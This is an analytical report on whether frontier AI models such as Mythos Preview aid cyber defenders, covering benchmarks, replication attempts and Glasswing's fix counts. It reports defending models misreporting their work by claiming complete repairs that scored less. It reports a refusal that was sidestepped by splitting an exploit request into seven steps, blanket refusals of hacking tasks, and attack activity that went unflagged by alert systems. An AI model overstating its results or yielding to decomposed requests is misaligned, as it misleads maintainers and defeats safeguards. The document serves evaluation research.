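The two tests used different flaws and pass marks, so the table can't show a trend from 2025 to 2026. The second test allows a more useful comparison, because its two OpenAI models ran in the same software on the same flaws. GPT-5.5, the newer model, succeeded at 40 more attacks than GPT-5.3-Codex but only three more repairs. Carlini and colleagues had written that general progress in coding improves both skills. Here attack improved far more than repair, though this is a single pair of models. GPT-5.3-Codex did better at repair than at attack, but the difference was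 small enough to be chance.

A model may also have seen the solutions to public flaws during training. Heldt and colleagues therefore added five software environments without public solutions, including some with flaws that maintainers had not yet fixed. Repair scores were higher than attack scores in two environments and lower in three. In two of those three, no system earned any credit for repair. The researchers chose software they knew well and scored attack and repair by different criteria, so the results don't establish whether AI helps attackers or defenders more overall.

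They also checked whether repairs lasted. In 92 of 524 test intervals (18%), another exploit succeeded after the defending model had stopped the original one. In some of these intervals, the model's work was unfinished. BountyBench tried only one exploit on each patch, so its 90% success rate probably includes some patches that a second exploit would have defeated.

Heldt and colleagues then let an attacking model read each patch and respond, and it won 115 of 117 rounds. This is not a general failure rate for AI patches. The attacker could also "win" because the patch had failed to build or had broken the program. The rounds came from continuing sessions, so they were not independent trials, and the researchers examined only five in detail.

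The defending models also overstated their success. On the nonpublic tasks, they reported a complete repair in 12 cases with known scores, but 9 of those repairs received less than full marks. A maintainer who receives a patch with an AI bug report therefore still has to check the patch.

### Investigating break-ins

Defenders also search security logs, trace what an intruder did and decide how to respond. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) objected that security evaluations focus on peak attacking ability and usually ignore cost. It tested many of the same models on 39 hacking challenges and 31 questions about two simulated incidents, a defaced website and a ransomware infection.

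GPT-5.5 solved the most hacking challenges, 94.1%, but earned 81.0% of the points for investigation, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved 76.2% of the challenges and earned 93.9% of the points. An attack score is therefore a poor substitute for a defensive one, even when the aim is only to choose between two models.

Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the hacking challenges, so its score of zero reflects Anthropic's restrictions more than the model's ability. It also refused at some point in 5 of 93 investigation attempts, though it still earned 88.4% of the points. Restrictions meant to stop attackers can also hinder defenders, but they had little effect on the defensive work in this test.

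The researchers found that extra spending helped attackers more than investigators. Raising the budget for the Chinese model DeepSeek v4 Flash from $0.80 to $2.10 per challenge lifted its attack score from 76.1% to 86.4%. Doubling its investigation budget from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its investigation score only from 73.0% to 73.9%. The investigation comparison starts from a higher budget, where there may have been less left to gain, so the contrast is weaker than it looks.

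The investigation scores are probably too high. The software company Splunk published the incidents in 2017, and some models could answer many questions without looking at the logs. For 23 of the 31 questions, the models also received context from earlier stages of the case. The security company Simbian altered the details in its threat-hunting benchmark to prevent memorisation, and SecurityBrief reported that leading models fell well short of working as defenders on their own.

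Researchers are filling some of the remaining gaps. *SecRespond* (2026) introduced a test in which a model examines a copy of a disk taken after a break-in and writes an incident report. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) pointed out that existing benchmarks did not cover finding flaws across a whole software project or tracing their root causes, and that patching tests covered few types of flaw. Kassianik and colleagues list at least four other defensive benchmarks from 2025 and 2026. But government testers do not regularly use defensive tests to judge new models. AISI's evaluation of Mythos Preview and its joint assessment of Kimi K3 report only attack scores.

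### Results from working defenders

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, by Britain's Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a month of weekly sessions in which teams from nine public bodies used frontier models to scan their published code. The teams found 407 weaknesses and fixed all the critical ones. The tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per weakness, not counting the staff time spent on checking and repairs.

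The pilot is better evidence of protection than an attack score, because real services became safer. But some of the 407 weaknesses were already known and under control, and at least one team ran ordinary scanning tools first and gave the results to a model. No comparison group searched the same code without AI, so the pilot can't show how many of the findings depended on the models.

*Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a similar exercise that AISI ran on a test copy of its own cloud platform. In two weeks, using less than £1,000 in tokens, several models found serious flaws that staff then fixed. One of these let an ordinary user reach other people's data. AISI's engineers thought routine review would have been unlikely to reveal it. This comparison with routine review is informal, but most claims about helping defenders offer less of a baseline.

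The test copy had the same detection systems as the real platform, so the exercise also showed what an intruder would face. A basic commercial alert system flagged none of the autonomous model's activity as a security event. A more advanced one caught some of its aggressive behaviour. These results come from a single organisation's system, but they give some idea of how detection systems respond to an attack, which tests on undefended ranges leave out.

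Asking a model to read the source code took the least effort to set up but the most human time overall. It produced the most "high" and "critical" warnings, many of which an experienced engineer judged less serious or impossible to exploit in practice. XBOW had made much the same complaint about Mythos Preview. This need not contradict Anthropic's launch review, in which hired experts mostly agreed with the model's severity ratings. A flaw can be severe in a program considered by itself but harmless in a system where another component blocks the attack.

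Unlike those two exercises, a biology study by AISI was an uplift trial. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says the odds of writing a feasible laboratory protocol were 4.7 times as high for non-experts with frontier models as for a group that used only the internet.

The evidence for security work is thinner. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey of the research, covers a randomised trial from 2023 in which Microsoft tested its assistant on 149 novice analysts. Those with the assistant worked 25.9% faster and were 7% more accurate. But Microsoft sells the assistant, participants knew whether they had it, and the underlying model, GPT-4, is now several generations old. The survey also covers a ten-month field study of 45 professional analysts. They most often asked GPT-4 to explain a command, and the study did not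 test whether the answers improved their work.

*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned trial that comes closer to what maintainers do. Participants repair flaws in Python programs, some with a chatbot's help and some without, and hidden tests check whether each flaw is gone. The researchers expect the chatbot to make people faster but their patches less secure. In a pilot with eight doctoral students, participants took an average of 13.8 minutes with the chatbot and 15.6 without it. Of the 16 patches written with the chatbot, 8 passed the security tests, compared with 7 of 16 written without it, and a difference of one patch is not evidence either way. The full trial is to have 60 participants, but they will use small, free models such as GPT-5 mini, so even a clear result will be hard to apply to Mythos Preview.

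## Would cheaper or public models have found the same flaws?

Cheaper or public models would probably have found some of the same flaws. Other models have recognised several of the flaws that Anthropic showcased in April, usually after someone had pointed them at the right file or function. It is much less clear that they would have found those flaws in an ordinary search. Mythos Preview's lead over other models also looks wider for building attacks than for finding flaws.

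These tests address the criticism that a list of flaws found by a restricted model shows the model's benefit only if other means would have missed those flaws or found them later. Still, a cheap model that could find a flaw doesn't protect anyone until someone runs it on the right code.

Public models were finding serious flaws before April. Davi Ottenheimer, a persistent critic of Anthropic's claims, pointed out in flyingpenguin's *Seventy-Five Cents Gets You an Anthropic Mythos Killer* that Carlini and colleagues had used Opus 4.6 to find more than 500 validated high-severity flaws for a February paper. AISLE, which sells an AI system for finding and fixing flaws, had been credited with 15 CVEs in the encryption library OpenSSL, including all 12 in one security release. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, wrote in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that the company used models from several developers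 and that Anthropic's were not consistently the best.

### Attempts to repeat the findings

Most of the attempts focused on two flaws. The simpler one, CVE-2026-4747, is in the FreeBSD operating system. A function in the kernel, the core of the system, copies a credential from a network packet into a 128-byte buffer. A header already takes up 32 bytes, which leaves 96, but the credential can be 400 bytes long. The extra 304 bytes overwrite neighbouring memory, which can let an attacker run code on the machine.

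The OpenBSD flaw is subtler. Computers number the data they send over a connection, and the numbers start again from zero after about 4.3 billion. If an attacker sends a number roughly half that range away from the current ones, OpenBSD's comparisons of the numbers contradict each other. The code then empties a list, tries to extend an entry that no longer exists, and crashes.

Fort reported a second set of tests in *System Over Model*. Vidoc Security, another security company, described its attempt in *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*. In *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model*, Niels Provos (2026) returned to the OpenBSD flaw, which he had introduced himself in 1998. Cisco, a Glasswing partner, reported in June on scanning its own products with six models.

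| Test | What the models saw | Did they search a whole codebase? | Were false alarms counted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fort, single functions | The flawed function with some context, plus a hint for OpenBSD | No | Later, for FreeBSD: 13 of 19 runs wrongly flagged the repaired function |
| Fort, single file | The FreeBSD file, before and after repair | No | Only for this flaw: 1 of 18 runs flagged it after repair |
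| Fort, kernel scan | Every FreeBSD kernel file, one at a time | Yes, looking for new flaws | No rate published |
| Vidoc Security | The affected file, with access to the rest of the project | No | No |
| Provos | OpenBSD's old code; other projects for new flaws | Only for the new flaws | No |
| Cisco | 1.8 billion lines of its own code | Yes | Under 3%, with one figure for all models |

All eight models in Fort's first test found the FreeBSD overflow, and the smallest cost $0.11 per million tokens. *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing* (Ottenheimer, 2026) described all eight as open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, but one was Google's closed Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. The OpenBSD flaw was much harder for them. One model explained it fully, another explained it partly, and a third called the code robust, even though Fort's prompt had suggested thinking about what happens when the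 numbers wrap around.

Two days after the launch, Fort added an update. A reader had noticed that one of the models also reported a vulnerability in the repaired FreeBSD function, so Fort tested the models several times on both the original and the repaired code. Three models flagged the repaired code on every run. Their success on the original is therefore weaker evidence of skill, since a model that always answers "vulnerable" would also have scored perfectly. However, they also calculated the buffer's size correctly or nearly so, which they would not have done by guessing blindly.

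Fort's second set of tests used a simple scanner that has a cheap model describe each file, look for flaws in it and then question its own findings several times. On the file containing CVE-2026-4747, six models detected the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model, was right every time on both the flawed and the repaired version. The improvement over the first test supports Fort's main argument that the software around a model can make up for a good deal of the model's weakness. But Fort had tuned the scanner's prompts for memory errors in C and C++, and expected it to miss most of the 15 OpenSSL flaws that AISLE had found with its full system. Fort did not report testing the scanner on the OpenBSD flaw.

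Fort used the scanner to search about 35,000 FreeBSD kernel files with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's cheapest model. Hundreds of candidate flaws remained after the scanner's filtering, and Fort examined the 30 to 40 with the highest confidence scores. A FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one bug, and the security team began investigating a 26-year-old memory error. Model fees for this scan, an OpenBSD scan and the comparisons between models totaled less than $100.

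A cheap model can find real bugs in a large system without being told where to look, but that doesn't show it would have led anyone to CVE-2026-4747. Fort argues that the scanner treats every file separately, so success on one file carries over to the whole kernel. A person would still have had to pick the report of this flaw out of hundreds, and Fort doesn't say how highly the scanner would have ranked it. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the blogger clearbluejar reran the scanner on about 50 related files with two open-weight models. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but Ottenheimer reports that the rerun eventually found it on a single consumer graphics card.

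Vidoc used stronger models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, in an open-source coding tool. The model divided the relevant file into pieces, and a separate copy investigated each piece. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a certificate flaw in the cryptography library Botan in all three runs. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw every time, while GPT-5.4 never did. Neither fully identified the flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL, another cryptography library. In wolfSSL, they located the right code and detected that a check was missing, but were wrong about which check it was and what an attacker could do as a result.

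Vidoc Security put the cost at under $30 per file. At $30 each, checking all 35,000 FreeBSD kernel files would cost about $1 million. The actual cost would be lower, because many files are short and a sensible search would start with the files most likely to have flaws, but the cost of checking one file is a poor guide to the cost of finding the right one. Vidoc also split the FreeBSD file into 42 pieces and did not report how many false findings came from the 41 pieces without the known flaw.

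Provos had Sonnet 4.6 examine the old OpenBSD code. It identified the flaw by reading the code, but it could not start OpenBSD in its container and so produced no proof. Provos then steered Opus 4.6 by hand until it had isolated the trigger, two values out of 4.3 billion, and crashed a working copy of the system. This is a weak test of discovery because Provos already knew exactly what the flaw was. The new vulnerabilities and bugs found in four widely used projects are better evidence. In one project, GLM 5.1, an open-weight Chinese model, found a memory flaw that had been there for 18 years. A smaller model could not run the procedure, and Provos concluded that it still requires a model of some minimum quality.

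Cisco's scan can't show that the results do not depend on Mythos, although Ottenheimer took it as proof. Cisco wrote that its method works with any of the six models, which included Mythos Preview and the restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber, but it published no results for each model, so Mythos Preview could have found most of the flaws or hardly any. The false-alarm rate also comes after both AI and human checking, so it isn't the rate of any model on its own. Ottenheimer had also complained about the missing methodology, in flyingpenguin's *Cisco's Mythos Post Throws Anthropic Under the Bus*.

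### The fix from 2007

Ottenheimer also objects that finding CVE-2026-4747 was "recall, not discovery". On this account, the code came from the University of Michigan. MIT corrected its copy in 2007, but FreeBSD imported an uncorrected copy in 2008 and never applied the fix. The model would have seen MIT's correction in its training data and would only have needed to notice that FreeBSD lacked it.

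Public sources confirm that the same mistake had appeared earlier in closely related code. MIT Kerberos' *fix CVE-2007-3999 svc_auth_gss.c buffer overflow* (2007) records a change on 4 September that made the equivalent function check the credential's length before copying it. The programmers revised the fix the next day because they had forgotten to subtract the 32 bytes of header. FreeBSD repaired its version on 25 March 2026, six days after Anthropic's report, according to Anthropic's public ledger entry, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN* (2026).

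None of this establishes that the model remembered the fix. Carlini confirmed to Ottenheimer that Mythos Preview had found the flaw, but Anthropic has not published reproduction steps that would show outsiders how. Even if the model did remember the fix, finding the flaw was useful to FreeBSD's users, who had been running the flawed code for about 17 years. Checking whether a known mistake survives in related software is ordinary security work.

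The objection weakens the flaw as evidence of unusual ability, and it weakens the replications for the same reason. Fort's and Vidoc's models had probably seen the 2007 fix too, so their success on this flaw may not carry over to flaws without a published precedent. Someone could also have found the problem without AI at any time after 2008 by comparing FreeBSD's code with MIT's, though apparently nobody did.

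Critics have a better case against Anthropic's public description of the flaw. The company said the flaw gave an attacker who had not logged in complete control of any machine running NFS, a file-sharing service. FreeBSD agrees that a client can trigger the overflow without authenticating, but it describes the person who could run code in the kernel as an authenticated user and says a particular module must be loaded.

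### Finding a flaw and recognising one

Supporters of Anthropic's claim reply that most of these tests skipped the hard part, which is finding the flawed code. A model given the right 60 lines doesn't have to search the several million others. For *Needles and haystacks* (2026), Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, tried to measure how much it helps to narrow the search this way. The company gave five models either the whole file or only the flawed function, told them to find the vulnerability, and repeated each test eight times.

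Across 80 attempts on whole files, no model fully identified either flaw. GPT-5.4 came closest, picking out the right FreeBSD function and part of the mechanism in two of its eight runs. When given only the FreeBSD function, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 found the flaw every time. On the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 gave one complete explanation and seven incomplete ones. In one answer, DeepSeek R1 described all the parts of the OpenBSD flaw and then concluded that the code was safe.

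Semgrep concluded that the models needed "extremely revealing hints", which is too strong for FreeBSD. The best models saw the overflow when given only the function. They missed the top score because it required details such as the exact size of the overflow, which depends on a limit set elsewhere in the code.

Searching the whole OpenBSD file, Opus 4.6 missed the flaw in all eight of Semgrep's runs but found it in all three of Vidoc's, most likely because Vidoc split the file into pieces and had the model investigate each one separately. That step is easy to automate, so Semgrep's result underestimates what a competent team could have done with the same model. However, Vidoc chose the file, so its runs don't show whether the model would have picked it out on its own.

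Cost comparisons have the same problem. Fort compared the price of a cheap model with what Anthropic spent on a complete search, and concluded that the cheap model cost less than a hundredth as much. Carlini and colleagues had reported that their thousand runs over OpenBSD cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the showcase flaw cost under $50, but they noted that this figure only makes sense in hindsight, because nobody knew beforehand which run would succeed.

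Public discussion often missed this distinction. Schneier and Lie wrote on Schneier on Security that AISLE had replicated "many of Anthropic's published anecdotes", but Fort's first post had tested only two, and most of the models failed on one of them. Ottenheimer reported that a setup using two smaller Anthropic models had produced eight findings for $0.75, two of which matched Anthropic's showcase. He didn't say whether the other six were real.

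*Will It Mythos?*, from the blog *I've done some things*, is a more demanding test. Its author collected nine flaws that Mythos had found and gave other models the right file and access to the rest of the project, but no description of the flaw. Each model had one try at each flaw. The best models to complete the test found four of the nine, and every model missed the same three, even in later repeats. Because the author chose only flaws that Mythos had found, Mythos gets nine out of nine automatically, and the test can't show how many of the other models' finds it would miss.

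Cloudflare, another Glasswing partner, came closer to a proper comparison by running other leading models in the same software as Mythos Preview. Those models found a fair number of the same bugs, but could not combine several small flaws into a working attack as Mythos Preview did.

### The gap in exploitation

That difference is clearer in tests of exploitation. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview five attempts at each of 50 known flaws in the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, it built a working exploit in 181 of the 250 attempts. Schneier and Lie put the previous flagship model's total at two. The 181 were successful attempts on the 50 known flaws, although Schneier and Lie described them as usable attacks on flaws that Mythos had found.

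Anthropic also worked with academics to run Mythos Preview on two newer benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and reported that it outperformed every other model tested. On ExploitBench, which uses flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Mythos Preview reached the most serious level of compromise on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, compared with one or two for GPT-5.5. The gap between the two models was far smaller in the official hacking tests.

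Fort accepts that Mythos Preview is better than the other models at exploiting flaws. None of the models in AISLE's first test proposed the method Mythos Preview used against FreeBSD, which was to split a long attack across 15 separate requests. Some suggested shorter attacks that might also work, but Fort never ran them. Fort argues that defenders seldom need a complete exploit, so the advantage matters less for a programme meant to help them.

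Provos is just as doubtful that finding flaws requires a restricted model, but disagrees with part of this. Provos thinks defenders need a demonstration that a flaw can be triggered, because otherwise they waste time on false alarms. For a memory error, a crash may be enough, and public models can often produce one. Judging a flaw's severity sometimes takes more than a crash. When Provos asked Opus 4.7 for a working exploit to confirm that a flaw was critical, the model refused. Provos then split the job into seven steps, and the model completed two before refusing again.

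### Flaws that Mythos missed

AISLE's strongest answer comes from its full commercial system, which is much more capable than the small scanner and has looked for new flaws in code that Mythos had already searched. Daniel Stenberg, lead developer of the data-transfer tool curl, wrote on daniel.haxx.se (2026) that the first Mythos report arrived on 6 May and covered 178,000 lines of code. In comments under *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, Fort said AISLE found six confirmed zero-days in curl after that scan and the repairs that followed, while Mythos had found one.

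This shows that a system built without special access can find flaws Mythos overlooked. It's weaker evidence of which system is better. AISLE already had five CVEs in curl by April and was checking proposed changes to the project, so Mythos was also working on code that AISLE had already searched, and could find only what AISLE had left. Neither company has published what it spent on curl, and AISLE doesn't say which models its system used there. The six flaws are therefore evidence about AISLE's system, but little evidence of what a cheap model could do without it.

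AISLE also counts three CVEs each for itself and Anthropic in one FreeBSD release cycle. It generously included CVE-2026-4747 in Anthropic's total, although FreeBSD had published it slightly too early to qualify. But the tally gives a minor bug the same weight as a flaw that lets an attacker take over a server.

The Vulnerability Initiative at the University of California, Berkeley keeps a broader count of zero-days found with AI. AISLE says it ranks first in three of the count's eight categories, ahead of Anthropic and Google. Fort elsewhere counts four categories in which AISLE is ahead of Anthropic, including the number of zero-days with a CVE and the number of those rated critical.

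A public tracker is useful for checking whether only one developer can do this work, but its totals are a poor measure of which model is better because they depend on how long each organisation has been searching, how much it spent and how quickly it publishes. AISLE has run its system on live software since mid-2025. Many of Anthropic's reports are still private, and not every repaired flaw gets a CVE. AISLE acknowledges that both companies may have unpublished findings.

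### What a fair comparison would need

All these comparisons start from a list of successes. A fair test has to use code that none of the competitors helped to choose and whose flaws the testers already know. The closest so far is Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here's how they compare to Mythos* (August 2026). It covers a single type of flaw, which lets a user reach someone else's data by changing an identifier in a request. Human reviewers had confirmed 144 of these flaws in four codebases.

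Mythos found 20 of the 144 flaws, or 13.9%, ranking 15th of 17 configurations. Claude Opus 5 found 38.2%. About 80% of Mythos's reports were correct, so it made roughly five false alarms. GLM 5.2, at $4.29 a run, found only about three more flaws than Mythos, and a slightly higher share of its reports were correct.

Mythos's poor result is partly due to the software used to run it. Semgrep could run the model only inside Anthropic's own code-scanning product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and it judged Mythos's answers by a different method. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, found 6.5 times as many flaws with one choice of surrounding software as with another. Semgrep also had no cost figure for Mythos.

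A better test could, for example, use 200 files, of which 40 contain one known flaw each and 160 are believed to be clean. Some of the clean files would be repaired versions of flawed code. A restricted model and a public one would run in the same software, and the known flaws would be too recent to be in either model's training data. The team using each model would have $20,000 to run it and to pay people $200 to check each report.

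| | Restricted model | Public model |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running the model | $10,000 | $2,000 |
| Reports checked | 50 | 90 |
| Cost of checking | $10,000 | $18,000 |
| Known flaws found, out of 40 | 30 | 24 |
| False alarms | 20 | 66 |
| Total cost per confirmed flaw | $667 | $833 |

The public model costs one-fifth as much to run, but the cost of its false alarms cancels out the saving. Suppose both models found the same 21 flaws, the restricted model alone found another 9, and the public model alone found another 3. The restricted model's developer could truthfully announce 30 flaws, but if defenders would otherwise have used the public model, the restricted model's benefit is the 9 flaws that only it found.

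Newer public models may find some of those 9 flaws. If the testers try one three months later and it finds 6 of them, the restricted model's benefit for those 6 was that they could be repaired up to three months earlier. Only the other 3 would still be flaws that the public model missed.

The test should also be larger than this one, because if the two models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would still occur about 15% of the time. The testers would need to repeat the runs, try each model in the software that suits it best as well as in shared software, and score exploits separately. They would also need to check any flaws reported in the supposedly clean files carefully, because a few might be real ones that nobody had noticed.

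## How many reported flaws were real, serious and fixed?

By 2 November 2026, maintainers had fixed 629 of the 5,087 open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, according to Anthropic's public dashboard. Perhaps 300 to 500 of the fixed flaws were serious. It is unclear how many of the other reports describe real flaws, because Anthropic sent most reports without an outside check. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck who has followed the programme since April, counted 217 fixes in Anthropic's ledger, but his count omits nearly two thirds of the fixes Anthropic knows about.

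### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Findings reach maintainers by two separate routes, although the dashboard looks like a single funnel. Outside security firms review some findings first. Anthropic sends the others directly and notes that these may include false positives.

| Stage, 2 November 2026 | Findings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
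| Judged real by the firms | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those judged real |
| Reported directly, without review | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 | 71.5% of reports |
| Patched upstream | 629 | 12.4% of reports, 1.7% of candidates |

Roughly 28,000 candidates, about three quarters of the total, had gone to neither a firm nor a maintainer, so no one outside Anthropic had looked at them.

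Of the 6,009 findings that the firms judged real, Anthropic reported 1,862 after review. Some of the other 4,147 are duplicates or known bugs, so there was nothing to report. But Anthropic acknowledges that many confirmed bugs are still waiting because of "capacity limitations". Maintainers' capacity may be part of the limit, since Anthropic considers how many reports they already have before contacting them, and some had asked it to slow down.

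When Anthropic opened the dashboard on 22 May, it showed 23,019 candidates, 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 patches. By November, candidates had grown by 65%, reports had tripled and patches had increased more than sixfold. The share of reports that led to a patch doubled, from 6.1% to 12.4%. In May, Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that maintainers had patched almost none of the flaws. That was fair at the time, and seven out of eight reports still have no known patch.

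These totals mix reports that are six months old with reports sent the week before. A better measure would be the share of reports sent in a given month that led to a fix. Anthropic doesn't publish that, but the May figures give a rough upper limit on the share fixed. If all 629 patches fixed flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, 39% of those 1,596 reports would have led to a fix after more than five months. Anthropic has since removed duplicates from its totals, so the real limit may be somewhat higher.

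In its May update, Anthropic wrote that a high- or critical-severity bug takes two weeks to patch on average, but by then maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs Anthropic had reported. The average presumably includes only those 75, which could not have included a bug that takes four months to patch.

Some smaller searches have much higher fix rates. Cornelißen's site runs its own AI-assisted search for flaws and reports that maintainers have fixed 80% of its 120 findings in 15 projects. That is 8 findings per project, almost the same as Anthropic's average of 7.5, so the number of reports per project doesn't explain the difference. Cornelißen attributes the high rate to checking every finding and including a reproducible proof before a maintainer sees it. The maintainers may also have been more responsive or had longer to work on the reports.

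### What counts as a true positive

The 94.2% figure applies to the one-sixth of candidates that outside firms reviewed. It is weak evidence about the reports that maintainers received, because 63% of those had not been through that review.

A true positive also may not be a new bug, or one that the maintainer will fix. If the firms reviewed 100 findings and rejected 6, the true positive rate would be 94%. But if 20 of the remaining 94 were already reported and another 14 were in code that an attacker can't reach, maintainers would have only 60 new bugs to fix. Anthropic calls its rate just "one proxy for impact" and the number of patches a more reliable one, though patches take longer to appear.

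VulnCheck questions how the rate could have risen from 90.8% in May to 94.2% in November when Anthropic had marked more than 1,600 ledger entries as duplicates and withdrawn 419 others. The duplicates don't contradict the rise, because the rate measures whether findings are real, and a bug that Anthropic lists twice is still real. But Garrity is right that the rate doesn't count distinct flaws. The 6,009 findings that the firms judged real could include the same flaw several times.

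Garrity also misread the duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic held on to them. According to the dashboard's glossary, Anthropic marks a ledger entry "duplicate" when it matches another of Anthropic's own findings, and withdraws an entry that matches an already known bug. The 1,654 duplicates therefore mean that Claude kept finding the same bugs and that Anthropic was slow to notice.

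Maintainers had probably received most of these duplicates. In early October, Anthropic said it had sent nearly 5,000 unreviewed reports directly to maintainers, but the November dashboard listed 3,225. Anthropic says it stopped counting many reported findings that it found to be duplicates, along with some it had withdrawn. The drop is close to the number of duplicates in the ledger.

Anthropic withdraws an entry if it retracts the finding, but also if it edits the details, because the edited version gets a new entry. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 419 withdrawals were false alarms.

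There is better evidence that others sometimes find or fix a flaw before Anthropic reports it. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In an earlier case, AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched upstream only if the fix came after its report, so these cases should not be among the 629.

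### How serious were the flaws?

The dashboard compares Claude's first severity rating with the outside firm's for 1,868 findings. The two matched exactly in 88.0% of cases, close to the 89% in Anthropic's launch review. But Claude was much less reliable when it rated a finding critical. The firms agreed with 170 of those 302 ratings and lowered 110 to high, 8 to medium and 14 to low.

If high and critical are treated as a single category, the firms kept 96% of the findings that Claude had put there. Anthropic's May update gave a much lower figure. Reviewers had by then assessed 1,752 findings that Claude had rated high or critical, and they confirmed only 62.4% as high or critical, though they judged 90.6% to be real.

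The difference between the May and November figures doesn't necessarily mean the model improved, because they cover different groups of findings. The May figure includes everything the reviewers assessed from those two categories, including findings they rejected. The November comparison covers only reviewed findings in the ledger, which lists what Anthropic has reported or plans to report. Those are less than a third of all the findings the firms have reviewed. Anthropic gives priority to severe findings, so one that a firm downgraded to low is less likely to be in the ledger. The May figure is therefore the better guide to Claude's judgment.

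Maintainers rated the flaws less severely than Claude did. Among findings that both had rated, Garrity found that Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, and maintainers 51.3%. Maintainers therefore agreed with at most 56% of Claude's high and critical ratings (51.3 ÷ 91.5). Anthropic attributes the gap to project-specific rules that maintainers apply and Claude doesn't see. Garrity suspects that nobody with expertise in severity wrote Claude's instructions, and complains that the ledger omits the scores for individual factors, such as how easily an attacker can reach the flaw. Without those scores, outsiders can't tell which factors Claude and the maintainers judged differently.

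In May, 75 of the 97 patched flaws (77%) were high or critical by Anthropic's ratings. If that share still holds, roughly 490 of the 629 flaws maintainers have fixed were serious. Using the maintainers' 51.3% instead gives roughly 320.

### VulnCheck's count

Garrity also looked beyond what Anthropic publishes. In April, about a week after the launch, he searched the whole CVE catalogue for the word "Anthropic", and VulnCheck reported 75 matching records. Of these, 35 described flaws in Anthropic's own products, such as Claude Code, or in other companies' integrations with them. The other 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or their collaborators with finding flaws, 28 of them in Firefox, nine in wolfSSL, and one each in FreeBSD, OpenSSL and the web server NGINX.

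He could tie only one of the 40 to Glasswing by name, the FreeBSD flaw CVE-2026-4747. This was weak evidence that the programme had achieved little, because most of its findings were still secret and the organisations that issue CVE numbers have no standard way of giving credit. The 40 also overstate Glasswing's share, since 30 of them were public before the programme was announced. Many of the Firefox flaws came from work with an earlier model.

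Since then, Garrity has kept a public list, drawing on CVE records, GitHub's security advisories, changes to the Linux kernel and Anthropic's ledger. He also reads advisories by hand to find cases that a search would miss. By late September, the list had 300 CVEs. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gave their severity as 39 critical, 141 high, 81 medium and 18 low, with the rest apparently unrated, so 60% were high or critical. By 9 November, the list had grown to 442.

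VulnCheck points out that 442 is only about 0.5% of the 93,450 CVEs published this year. The comparison is a useful check on the launch publicity, but a poor measure of the programme's value. The total covers the work of security researchers and companies worldwide, and includes many minor flaws. A CVE is also usually published at the end of the process, so most of Anthropic's recent findings couldn't have one yet.

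Anthropic counts 230 CVE records and 503 GitHub advisories. Adding these doesn't give the number of flaws, because one flaw may have both, or even two CVE numbers, as one FreeBSD finding does. VulnCheck's count of 442 is higher than Anthropic's 230 mainly because its scope is wider. For example, Firefox accounted for most of Garrity's first 40 but doesn't appear among the public CVEs on the dashboard.

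### 217 fixes or 629?

Garrity's most widely reported finding was that only 217 flaws had been fixed. Poireault (2026) repeated it in the Infosecurity Magazine article *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic had not responded to the magazine by publication.

The 629 on the dashboard are all the reported flaws for which Anthropic knows of a released fix, while the 217 are ledger entries with the status "fixed". Cornelißen compared the two sources and concluded that the 217 are part of the 629.

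Nearly all of the other 412 must still be marked "disclosed" in the ledger, judging by the figures that Poireault published. These list 217 entries as "fixed", 4,866 as "disclosed", 193 as not yet reported by Anthropic, 1,654 as duplicates and 419 as withdrawn. The "fixed" and "disclosed" entries add up to 5,083, almost exactly the 5,087 reports on the dashboard. Alan Coopersmith, an engineer at Oracle, had explained to a security mailing list in May that "disclosed" on Anthropic's dashboard means that a flaw has been reported to the maintainer, not that it is public.

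The same gap shows up in earlier versions of the two sources:

| | May | September | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Ledger entries | 1,611 | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Patched upstream, on the dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Status "fixed", in the ledger | 27 | 202 | 217 |

VulnCheck wrote that Anthropic had "fixed just 15 more" flaws between September and November. That matches the ledger's labels, but the dashboard's count of fixes rose by 208 over the same period. Garrity had pointed out the mismatch in his September article, when the dashboard showed 421 fixes and the ledger 202, but his main takeaways in November give only the ledger's figure.

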